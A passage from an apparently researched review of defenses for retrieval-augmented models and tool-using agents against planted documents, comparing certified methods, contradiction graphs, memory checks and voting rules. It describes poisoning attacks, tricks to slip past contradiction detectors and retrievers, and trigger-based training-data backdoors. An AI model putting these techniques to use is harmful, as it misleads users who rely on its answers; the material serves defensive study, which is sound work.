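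On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, the system's certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that no planted document could have caused a wrong answer on 38 of the 100 questions tested. When the researchers planted false passages, the system answered 72% correctly. Its accuracy against the best possible attack must therefore lie between 38% and 72%. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten documents were planted.

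A certificate can be used to evaluate a system, but not to warn of problems during deployment. Computing it requires the right answer and a set of documents known not to be planted, and a deployed system has neither.

Isolation can also make answers worse when nobody is attacking. Standard RAG scored 78.4 on the biographies and RobustRAG scored 64.8, because a list of keywords leaves out much of the information a long answer needs. RobustRAG matched standard RAG on short answers in the original tests, but in a later comparison on Mistral-7B it lowered accuracy from 64% to 56% on RealtimeQA and from 56.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions.

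### Finding the largest set without contradictions

That comparison comes from Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, who isolate the documents only to decide which ones to trust. The model then reads the trusted documents in full:

1. Retrieve the documents in order of search rank.
2. Have the model answer from each document alone, and drop those that yield "I don't know".
3. Test every pair of answers for contradiction, using a small model trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another.
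4. Draw a contradiction graph, with a node for each document and an edge between any two whose answers contradict each other.
5. Find the largest set of documents with no edges between them. If several sets tie, choose the one with the higher-ranked documents.
6. Give the model the question and the documents in that set.

For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 tie with documents 1, 2 and 5 for the largest set, the system uses 1, 2 and 3. A program can find the largest set by checking every combination of documents. Twenty documents have about a million combinations, which take milliseconds to check. In a test with ten documents and Mistral-7B, the whole process took 0.61 seconds per question, compared to 0.17 seconds for standard RAG.

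### What the proofs assume

Shen and colleagues prove two theorems about this rule. The simpler one assumes perfect conditions, in which honest documents never contradict each other and every planted document contradicts every honest one. The honest documents therefore form a set with no edges. Any such set that includes a planted document must exclude all the honest ones, so it can't be larger than the planted group. If fewer than half the documents are planted, the largest set consists of exactly the honest documents. With ten documents, the rule withstands up to four planted ones.

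The other theorem allows for mistakes in detecting contradictions, but it assumes that at most one fifth of the documents are planted. If the error rates are low enough, the probability of selecting a planted document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. For 15 documents, three of them planted, one choice of the theorem's constants requires the detector to report a false contradiction in fewer than about 2% of pairs of honest documents and miss fewer than about 25% of the contradictions between honest and planted documents.

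The proof assumes that at most one fifth of the documents are planted, but the rule may withstand more. In 5,000 simulated graphs per setting, with a false-contradiction rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%, planted documents almost never entered the largest set until they made up more than about three of 10 documents or seven of 20.

Both the proof and the simulations assume that detection errors are independent. This assumption is weak because an attacker who finds wording that the detector misses can reuse it in every planted document, and the detector will probably miss it each time.

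Both theorems concern which documents the system selects, not what the model does with them. They also assume that a document has the same effect alone as alongside others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write a text that leads the model to a correct answer when read alone but a false one when read with other documents. RobustRAG is less vulnerable to this attack because its last step uses only keywords.

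### How well the graph works in tests

The table shows accuracy on the 100 RealtimeQA questions when one of ten documents contained a planted false claim, repeated ten times. That document was ranked either first or last.

| Model and method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, standard RAG | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 56% | 53% | 55% |
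| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG was nearly as accurate as standard RAG when there was no attack, and an attack lowered its accuracy by at most six points. However, the attack was generic, and both models tested are old.

When the four lowest-ranked of ten documents contained planted instructions, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with Mistral-7B, twice RobustRAG's 26%. The researchers had replaced every document that lacked the right answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it, which left far more documents supporting the right answer than a real search would return.

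They also tried an attack aimed at the contradiction test, using a version of the system for 50 documents. This version draws 20 pairs of documents, favoring high-ranked ones, has the model answer from each pair, and builds the graph from the 20 answers. The planted text was an instruction to answer "A or B", where A is the correct answer. The detector rarely flags "A or B" as contradicting A. When the planted document ranked first, the attack raised the share of questions on which that document reached the final set from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it saw "A or B" next to documents that supported A.

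The 61.4% for the ordinary attack is more worrying. Shen and colleagues calculate that if planted documents hold 10% of the total weight, there is about a 98% chance that at least half of the 20 pairs contain none of them. The planted document at rank 1 started with almost exactly that weight, yet it reached the final set on most questions. They note that many honest documents are irrelevant and drop out, which increases the influence of a planted document that remains. At rank 25, the planted document reached the final set on only 12.3% of questions, and at rank 50, on 0.8%.

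### The same rule in merging and argumentation

Shen and colleagues present ReliabilityRAG's rule as a graph problem, and it follows from the definitions that belief merging and formal argumentation also contain this rule. Merging with drastic distance and sum accepts what the largest consistent sets of sources support. In argumentation, each edge of the contradiction graph is a mutual attack, so the stable extensions are the contradiction-free sets to which no other document can be added without creating a contradiction. ReliabilityRAG selects the largest of these.

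Compared with merging, only the tie-break is new, since merging would leave tied answers open.

The match with merging is exact when every document names a single answer and the detector makes no mistakes. Otherwise the two can differ, because the graph records contradictions only between pairs. Suppose one document says that the agency's head is A or B, another says B or C, and a third says A or C. If the agency has only one head, any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. The graph has no edges, so ReliabilityRAG would keep all three documents. Merging would instead produce a three-way tie between A, B and C.

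The graph also compares only the documents' answers to the question, so two documents that name A as the head but give different dates for the appointment would count as consistent. A planted document could therefore answer the question correctly and still carry a false claim about something else into the final prompt.

### Guarantees based on embeddings

Other defenses look for documents whose embeddings, or numerical representations, differ from the rest, instead of comparing answers. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate model that has read the question. They subtract the change that all the documents share, find a robust center of what remains, and keep the documents closest to that center, up to half of the total.

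They prove that the selected half contains no planted documents if fewer than half the documents are planted, the rest cluster tightly, and the planted ones lie far enough from that cluster. A system can't check the last two conditions on a live question without knowing which documents are planted.

With one planted document among ten, attack success rates were at most 11% across three models, three datasets and three attacks. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 38% to 3%. But the same model's accuracy without an attack also fell, by 7 points on Natural Questions and by about 15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. With Mistral-7B, wrong answers caused by the attack outnumbered correct answers once about four of the ten documents were planted.

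Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker guarantee in *PRA-RAG*. Their system retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It looks for the group at the center of the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups' embeddings, then gives the model a weighted average of that group's documents. The guarantee limits the angle by which planted documents can move the result, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is right. The limit is also loose, averaging 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack.

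The method needs more than half of the groups to be free of planted documents. One planted document leaves 35 clean groups of 56, which is enough, but two leave only 20. The guarantee therefore covers one planted document in eight, although the paper labels this setting a 20% poisoning rate. Within that limit, the method cut attack success from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62% in the same Mistral-7B test.

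RAGPart works earlier, when the system chooses which documents to retrieve. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) designed it in *RAGPart & RAGMask* to defend against documents with inserted text that makes them rank highly for a question. It cuts each document into fragments, averages the fragments' embeddings within different combinations, and retrieves the documents that rank highly for the most combinations. Five fragments in groups of three give ten combinations, and if two fragments contain the attacker's text, three of the ten include both. The proof assumes that one bad fragment in a combination does no harm, so only those three count as poisoned, and the other seven, a majority, determine the result.

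This guarantee is based on the number of bad fragments within a document, not the number of planted documents among those retrieved. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their defenses can't stop a plain false statement such as "The capital of France is Berlin", which matches the question as naturally as the truth does.

The table compares the guarantees.

| Method | What the proof covers | Main conditions |
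|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The worst possible answer to a test question | A stated number of planted documents, with any content |
| ReliabilityRAG | No planted document in the selected set | Under half planted with perfect detection, or at most one fifth with limited, independent errors |
| RAGSentinel | No planted document in the selected set | Under half planted, with honest and planted documents well separated |
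| PRA-RAG | How far the combined embedding can move | More than half of the document groups clean |
| RAGPart | The attacker's document isn't retrieved | Few bad fragments, and one per combination does no harm |

### Why half is the ceiling

If it detected contradictions perfectly, ReliabilityRAG would keep the seven documents that name A in case 1 and the seven that name B in case 2, and answer correctly both times. In case 3, it would keep the six planted documents that name B and answer wrongly. The majority rule gives the same results, but they may still be better than those of a model that reads all ten documents together, because each document counts once, however confidently it is worded.

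No aggregation rule can guarantee the right answer when half of the documents are planted. Suppose five documents name A and five name B. Either A is right and the documents naming B are planted, or the reverse. The rule receives the same ten documents in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong in at least one of them. The same reasoning applies when more than half are planted, because a rule that sided with four honest documents against six planted ones would also side with four planted documents against six honest ones.

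If a system abstains unless enough documents agree, raising the number required can make a wrong answer harder to force, but it also makes the right answer easier to block. Suppose all the honest documents are right, and the system answers only if at least q of the ten documents agree, where q is more than five. An attacker then needs to plant q of the ten to force a wrong answer, but only 11 − q to block the right one. Those numbers are six and five when q is 6, and eight and three when q is 8.

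The ceiling applies when the attacker could have planted any of the documents. If four documents were known to come from sources the attacker couldn't reach, a system could follow those four and ignore the other six. The model's own answer might also help, since an attacker who only plants documents can't change it. However, that answer can be out of date.

Researchers disagree about whether search rank provides this kind of information. Shen and colleagues argue that it does, because search engines have spent more than two decades making it hard to push a bad page to the top. Xiang and colleagues assume that attackers can manipulate both rank and timestamps, so their certificates ignore both. The right choice probably depends on the retriever. If it ranks documents only by their similarity to the question, an attacker can often get a planted document to the top by copying the question into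 it, and breaking ties by rank would then favor that document.

### When honest documents are few, silent or out of date

The limit is half of the documents that answer the question, which can be far fewer than half of those retrieved. In the search results that Shen and colleagues used, only 26% of documents for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA contained the right answer word for word. At those rates, about two or three of ten documents would state the answer, and three planted ones could match or outnumber them. If five of the seven honest documents in case 1 didn't mention who heads the agency, they would contradict neither answer, and the planted documents would win by three to two.

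Reading each document in isolation can itself cause documents to yield no answer, since a question may require one fact from each of two documents. This probably explains much of RobustRAG's poor performance on HotpotQA. When Quan and colleagues tested it there without an attack, its accuracy was 55% to 57%, depending on the model, compared with 71% to 76% for standard RAG. On Natural Questions, the drop was only 6 to 11 points.

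Honest documents can also contradict each other because a fact has changed. Suppose that in case 2, where B is the new head, only four of the seven honest documents are up to date and the other three still name A. The three planted documents also name A, so the largest consistent set contains six documents with the wrong answer, and the attacker succeeds with three documents out of ten. ReliabilityRAG's guarantee doesn't apply because the honest documents disagree. RAGSentinel would have a similar problem, since the first accurate reports of a change could look like outliers among older pages.

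Dates could resolve some of these conflicts. But for short-answer questions, ReliabilityRAG prompts the model to reply with keywords only, so the contradiction test would probably compare just the two names. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could look for several large sets of high-ranked documents and summarize the view in each, or ask the user to clarify the question.

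## Should the model's own answer count as evidence?

The model's closed-book answer can break a tie between documents, because an attacker who only adds documents can't change it. The system has to get this answer before it retrieves anything, so that the model hasn't read any planted text. With that answer as extra evidence, a rule for resolving conflicts can choose correctly even when most of the documents are planted.

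### How often memory is right

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a system would lose by ignoring the model's memory. The researchers took about 1,000 questions from four standard sets and used Google Search to collect ten passages for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's knowledge conflicted with the retrieved passages on 19.2% of the questions. In these conflicts, the model's memory was right 47.4% of the time and the passages were right 52.6% of the time. The two figures add to 100%, so they apparently leave out conflicts in which both were wrong.

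Nobody had tampered with the search results in this test, and the model's memory was still right almost as often as they were. The questions probably favored memory, since they came from public benchmarks that are likely to overlap with the model's training data. Memory would do worse on questions about current officeholders or prices.

A model's memory and the documents it retrieves are also not fully independent, because models learn from much of the same web that search engines cover. If many pages repeat a mistake, the model may have learned it and the retriever may find it again. Agreement between memory and documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

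### How memory can fail

A closed-book answer can be out of date or wrong from the start, and the model's confidence often doesn't reveal either problem. An attacker may also be able to corrupt the model's knowledge by planting text where developers will collect it for training.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text it takes to poison a model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made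 up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

This doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a false fact. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poisoned documents. But every training document that names an agency's real head contradicts a false claim about who heads it. The number needed is therefore probably higher for well-known facts and could be quite low for obscure ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a second attack, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German.

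*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) includes attacks on a model's beliefs and argues that they would probably get past most filters. It estimates, based on earlier work, that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a training dataset by tampering with Wikipedia alone.

Poisoned training data affects only models trained after the attack, whereas a planted document can work as soon as the retriever finds it. A false page that stays online long enough could also end up in the next model's training data. If that model learned the false claim, a system that checked retrieved documents against the model's memory might then treat the claim as confirmed.

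### Defenses that consult memory

Astute RAG, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, turns the model's knowledge into another document:

1. The model writes a short passage from memory about the question, or none if it has no reliable information.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as coming from memory or from outside.
3. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones.
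4. It proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups seem, and picks one.

In its own paper's tests, Astute RAG was the only retrieval method that roughly matched or beat the model's closed-book accuracy when none of the retrieved passages helped. But it doesn't give the model's memory a fixed weight. The model decides how much to trust each group of passages while reading them all together, so a persuasive planted document can still influence the decision.

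*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a filtering step before a similar process. It first divides the retrieved documents into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a cluster whose texts are suspiciously alike, since attackers often generate several versions of one text. The model then writes what it knows in under 50 words, combines this with the remaining documents, and judges whether its own knowledge or the outside information is more reliable.

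The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with five retrieved documents and one text planted by PoisonedRAG.

| Dataset | Closed-book accuracy | Attack success without memory | Attack success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70% | 34% | 9% |
| MS-MARCO | 75% | 35% | 11% |
| HotpotQA | 38% | 32% | 18% |

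Memory reduced attack success by about 25 points on the two datasets where the model could answer most questions unaided, but by only 14 points on HotpotQA, where it could answer far fewer. Three datasets can't establish a trend, but this is what one would expect if the protection came from having the right answer in memory. Memory also raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 64% to 82% when there was no attack.

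How the system used memory also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues removed the whole conflict-resolution stage, an attack with one planted text succeeded on 50% of Natural Questions items. When they kept that stage but removed the clustering, an attack with five planted texts succeeded 39% of the time, versus 2% for the full system. Memory alone therefore gave limited protection against many planted documents.

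They also tested Astute RAG on the same model. With one planted text, the attack success rate was 11% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA, close to TrustRAG's results. On MS-MARCO it was 41%, even though the model could answer three quarters of those questions from memory.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own knowledge to help decide which documents to discard. The first layer groups documents by their embeddings and keeps the largest group, and the second removes documents that begin by repeating the question. In the third, a model answers the question without documents, then compares each document's claim with that answer. It drops a document only if the two strongly contradict each other and the document gives no evidence of a genuine change. If the model isn't confident, it keeps the document.

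Used alone, the memory check did not reduce PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions, which was 68% with the check and 67% without any defense. The check was more useful against an attacker who reworded the question to get past the second layer. In that case, adding it to the other two layers cut attack success from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

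The check also discarded legitimate documents that were worded differently from what the model expected. Adding the check to the other layers raised the success rate of the ordinary version of PoisonedRAG from 3% to 9% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. Deleting whatever contradicts the model's memory can help the attacker by removing legitimate documents that compete with the planted ones.

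Bin Munir and colleagues also tried ten questions about events after the model's training cutoff. The check made no judgment on any of them and dropped none of the 50 honest documents. This is reassuring, but on those questions the model had no answer of its own that could conflict with the documents. Case 2 of the ten-document example is a harder test because the model is confident in an outdated answer.

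The exception for genuine changes is meant for such cases, but CorruptRAG could exploit it by claiming that the answer has changed. Neither the *TRIS* nor the *TrustRAG* experiments included CorruptRAG, so their results provide little evidence about planted text written specifically to discredit the model's memory.

### Knowing the answer and using it

A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at resisting false documents. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They wrote a reference article for each question and made corrupted versions, some of which confidently gave a wrong answer. The table compares closed-book accuracy with accuracy when the system could retrieve only these confidently wrong versions, averaged over three levels of subtlety.

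| Model | Closed-book | With false articles | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 52.2% | −34.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 29.9% | −53.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 74.7% | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 50.4% | −26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 27.2% | −15.1 |

All five models would have scored higher without the articles. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly on its own than Opus 4.6 but scored about 45 points lower when given false articles. The system retrieved five articles per question, but each question had only one article at a given level of subtlety, so most errors probably came from a single relevant false text.

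The models did much better when true and corrupted articles were mixed. In that mix, about 79% of what the system retrieved was corrupted in some way, often harmlessly, and accuracy ranged from 74.7% to 95.0%.

Yang and colleagues caution that the models ran on different serving systems, which may explain some of the differences between them. A Claude model also wrote the corrupted articles, but this can't easily explain Opus's resistance, since Sonnet 4 belongs to the same family and was misled far more often. Five models are too few to rule out a weak link between knowledge and resistance, but the results show that high closed-book accuracy doesn't guarantee resistance.

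Models can also make the opposite mistake and rely on memory when instructed not to. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models that graded answers against a supplied reference. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, so a judge following its instructions should have accepted any answer that matched it. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

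The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. When the researchers chose a replacement that agreed with what the judge already believed, the drop in scores almost disappeared, which suggests that memory caused the errors. Larger models weren't consistently better, and neither more detailed instructions nor step-by-step reasoning in the prompt solved the problem. A version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason scored 85.2% with the random SciQ replacements, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version.

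The two experiments can't be compared directly, because one called for the true answer and the other for agreement with a reference. But they suggest that a developer can't count on a model to give its memory the right weight for the task. A system could instead record the model's closed-book answer first and weight it by a fixed rule.

### Treating memory as the status quo

Research on voting with fake voters offers one such rule. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every vote should include the status quo as an option, because a proposal is always a choice between some change and the present situation. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, use this idea to protect votes against Sybil attacks. They want a rule to have two properties:

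- **Safety.** A change wins only if a majority of the honest voters support it.
- **Liveness.** The honest voters can bring about a change if enough of them agree, however the fake voters vote.

Let s be the share of all votes that are fake, so that 1 − s is the honest share. For safety, the worst case is that every fake vote supports the change. The change should then win only if more than half of the honest votes support it too, so its total share must exceed:

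s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

Any lower threshold would be unsafe, because the fake votes plus slightly under half of the honest ones could reach it.

For liveness, the worst case is that every fake vote opposes the change. The most support it can get is then 1 − s, from all the honest voters together. This must exceed the threshold:

1 − s > (1 + s)/2

Multiplying by 2 gives 2 − 2s > 1 + s, so s must be less than 1/3. Once a third of the votes are fake, the fake voters can block any change.

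*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding virtual votes for the status quo and then taking a simple majority gives the same result. The number of virtual votes should equal the number of fake ones. If three of ten votes are fake (s = 0.3), the rule adds three virtual votes. A change with b votes then wins if b > (10 − b) + 3, so it needs at least seven.

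They also prove that no other rule can be both safe and live once s reaches one third. Suppose four of ten votes are fake, and a live rule lets six honest votes for a change defeat four fake votes against it. Now suppose instead that four of the six votes for the change are fake. The tally is the same, so the rule approves the change again, although the honest voters oppose it four to two.

Neither paper applies this theory to language models. One can extend it to them by treating the closed-book answer as the status quo and each document as a voter. The analogy is imperfect because keeping the status quo always counts as safe in a vote, while a system that keeps an outdated answer is wrong.

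With s set to 0.3, seven of the ten documents must name B to overturn a closed-book answer of A. This gives the right answer in all three cases:

- In case 1, three documents name B, so the system keeps A.
- In case 2, seven documents name B, so the system switches to B.
- In case 3, six documents name B, so the system keeps A.

This is equivalent to giving memory a weight of m = 3 in the rough scoring formula for models' habits. That formula included no basis for choosing m, but here m is the number of planted documents the system expects.

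The result in case 3 is partly luck, because six of the ten documents are planted, twice the share the rule allows for.

Case 2 would fail if even one of its seven honest documents didn't name the agency's head. Only six of nine votes would go to B, and the three virtual votes would produce a six-to-six tie, so the system would keep the outdated answer. Meir and colleagues give a general limit for voters who abstain. A rule can be both safe and live only if 3s + 2u < 1, where u is the share of all voters who are honest but don't vote. With two planted documents out of ten, this allows one silent honest document, and with three it allows none. The limit assumes that silent voters have opinions the result should respect, which is not true of a page on another subject. A retrieval system could ignore silent documents and compute s from the rest, but that would raise the planted share.

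The system also has to estimate s. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. A similar check on a document database would estimate the average share of planted documents, but the share could be far higher for the questions an attacker targets.

### The same evidence with a different right answer

Case 4 reverses case 3, so A is out of date and B heads the agency. The six documents naming B are honest, and the four naming A are planted. The system receives the same input as in case 3, including a closed-book answer of A with probability 0.8. The table compares three rules in all four cases.

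| Rule | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the closed-book answer | A (right) | A (wrong) | A (right) | A (wrong) |
| Follow the majority of documents | A (right) | B (right) | B (wrong) | B (right) |
| Keep A unless seven documents name B | A (right) | B (right) | A (right) | A (wrong) |

The status-quo rule now does no better than the majority rule, since each fails once. If all honest documents are right, three virtual votes for A raise the number of planted documents the system can withstand from four to six when A is right, but lower it to three when A is out of date. Counting memory as evidence therefore helps only if memory is right often enough to make up for the extra errors when it isn't.

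Probability theory doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the 0.8 is accurate, each document independently has a 0.3 chance of being planted, and planted documents always name the wrong answer. Four planted documents are then (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as likely as six. This outweighs the 4-to-1 odds in favor of A and gives B a probability of 58%. But if an attacker who can plant four documents is just as likely to plant six, the counts favor neither answer, and A keeps its probability of 80%.

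The choice between A and B thus depends on an assumption about the attacker that the system can't check by counting documents. It also depends on whether the 0.8 already allows for the chance that the agency's head has changed since training. A model's stated confidence usually doesn't allow for such changes. To tell case 3 from case 4, a system would need evidence beyond its memory and the document counts, such as an official record of when the post last changed hands or proof of who published each document.

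## How do tool-using agents handle conflicting evidence now?

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The tool may be a search engine, a program that runs code, or a sub-agent, which is a second model that takes over part of the task. The rules in the previous sections start from a fixed set of documents, whereas an agent collects its evidence as it works.

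What an agent reads first affects what it reads later. In the ten-document example, an agent that opened one page naming B might next search for news of B's appointment, and most of the results would name B too. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, tested an attack that exploits this weakness in 3,520 simulated research runs. The attacker planted pages that contained no instructions and only introduced a made-up measure for comparing the options. The option the attacker favored came out on top in 16% to 28% of reports.

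*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early, but its symptoms appeared only much later.

Finally, an agent can act on a false belief. *KC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents given conflicting information, lists querying the wrong account and exposing private data as possible results. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) therefore scores what an agent does in its browser after seeing a misleading chart, not how well it reads the chart.

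### When a tool returns the wrong answer

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) asked seven models each question twice, once using only their own knowledge and once using only tools. The questions came from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned for tool use. The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but the rates it reports for the seven models average about 40%.

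The tool was not always the better source. When GPT-4o's tool-based answer conflicted with its answer from memory, the tool-based answer was right about half the time, the answer from memory about a fifth of the time, and neither in the rest. For the small Llama model, conflicts in which memory was right made up 38.1% of all questions, while those in which the tool was right made up only 1.2%. The model probably struggled to use the tools at all.

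Each model then had to resolve its own conflicts. When exactly one of the two answers was right, GPT-4o gave a wrong final answer about 42% of the time, whichever source was right. That is only slightly better than choosing between the two answers at random. These models are now old, and the study didn't control how the tools went wrong.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of three tools to give 14 newer models false content. They measured how often the agent repeated this content in its final answer (the adoption rate), and how often it did so on items the model could answer correctly without the tool (the override rate).

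| Tool | Task | What the researchers altered | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | The right answer, replaced with a plausible wrong one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Summarizing papers and novels | One main claim in the sub-agent's summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 300 arithmetic problems | The printed numbers, by 1% to 100% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

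The search figures are the hardest to interpret because the same wrong answer apparently replaced the right one in every search, leaving the agent no accurate page to compare it with. Deferring to search results is usually sensible for facts that change often, but agents also deferred on facts that can't change. All 14 models had learned that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. Agents even adopted unrelated values, such as "11" for the German chancellor's name, 12.6% of the time.

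The arithmetic errors are harder to excuse because the four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided. They still adopted the altered result on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Muse Glimmer-30B did so on only 4.7%, but it gave up 59.1% of its right answers when using web search, so resistance to one faulty tool doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

How the result reached the model also mattered. Six models adopted 40.2% of altered code results when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when a user supplied the same output. For search results, the difference was small. The two setups also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so trust in the tool may not be the only cause of the gap in code results. Still, a model that rejects a false document in its prompt may accept the same false claim from a tool.

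Yang and colleagues ran a smaller version of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the false answer about half the time, and they gave up 33% to 40% of their correct answers. This is better than the average of the 14 models but still high. The developers have since released newer models.

Errors from several tools can add up. In tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy when both tool results were correct. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 26% when both were wrong.

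### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce this reliance. The table shows the average effect of three added instructions on six models.

| Added instruction | Accuracy with correct search results | Adoption, search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
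| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts and explain your answer | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Instructing the models to compare results with memory reduced their adoption of false results most for search and sub-agents, but it also led them to reject some correct results. Instructing them to verify results had a smaller effect for search and sub-agents but did not lead them to reject correct results. None of the instructions brought adoption of false search results below two thirds.

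Labels had a similarly modest effect. Accurately marking the altered search results as having low reliability, and telling the models to consider the label, reduced average adoption only from 75.4% to 70.3%.

Further training helped even less. It reduced adoption of false results by at most 4.7 percentage points in any model, and that reduction came with a 1.7-point loss of accuracy on correct results. Training on examples of agents resisting false results sometimes increased adoption.

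A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of three open models separated correct from altered code results almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993, so the models did encode the difference. Pushing the activations in the direction that distinguished the two usually made the models adopt altered results less often. But it brought only limited gains in accuracy, and a strong push also made answers based on correct results worse.

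### One misleading page among honest ones

Three other studies added misleading material but left genuine evidence available to the agent. This setup resembles an attack on a live search agent more than the poisoning of a fixed document collection.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 test cases for *SAFESEARCH*, 60 for each of five risks: hidden advertising, bias, harmful output, planted instructions and misinformation. In each case, they added one unreliable page to the end of the real results from the agent's first search only. They tested 17 models in up to three designs. With GPT-4.1-mini, the page had its intended effect in 90.5% of runs when the system searched once and then answered, 77.8% when the model could call the search tool itself, and 57.4% in a deep-research design, which splits a question into parts and searches in rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tool calling, the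 rate was 4.6%.

The choice of model made a large difference. The overall rates probably exaggerate the danger, because they cover only cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Comparing planted instructions with misinformation is more informative. In the deep-research design, planted instructions succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, and misinformation succeeded 57.1% of the time. Developers seem to have made more progress against planted instructions than against misinformation.

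*DRNoise* (2026) isolates the effect of a single false document. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must combine several records to find an answer, such as which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right answer, but no single record states it. The researchers ran each task once with only the true records and once with an added document that stated a wrong answer outright, such as a trade-press review naming the wrong supplier.

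| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Right answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The test is harsh because a model's own knowledge can't help with the invented tasks, and only the false document answers the question directly. Replacing one chain of records with a true report that stated the answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% in the comparison run to 63%.

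Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested long reports instead of short answers. They gave 100 research tasks to two open research systems, each running on three models. For each task, they supplied documents that supported a false conclusion, and they counted a failure only if the report endorsed that conclusion. The failure rate was 0% with no such document, 54.7% with one and 61.0% with three, and did not rise further with four or five.

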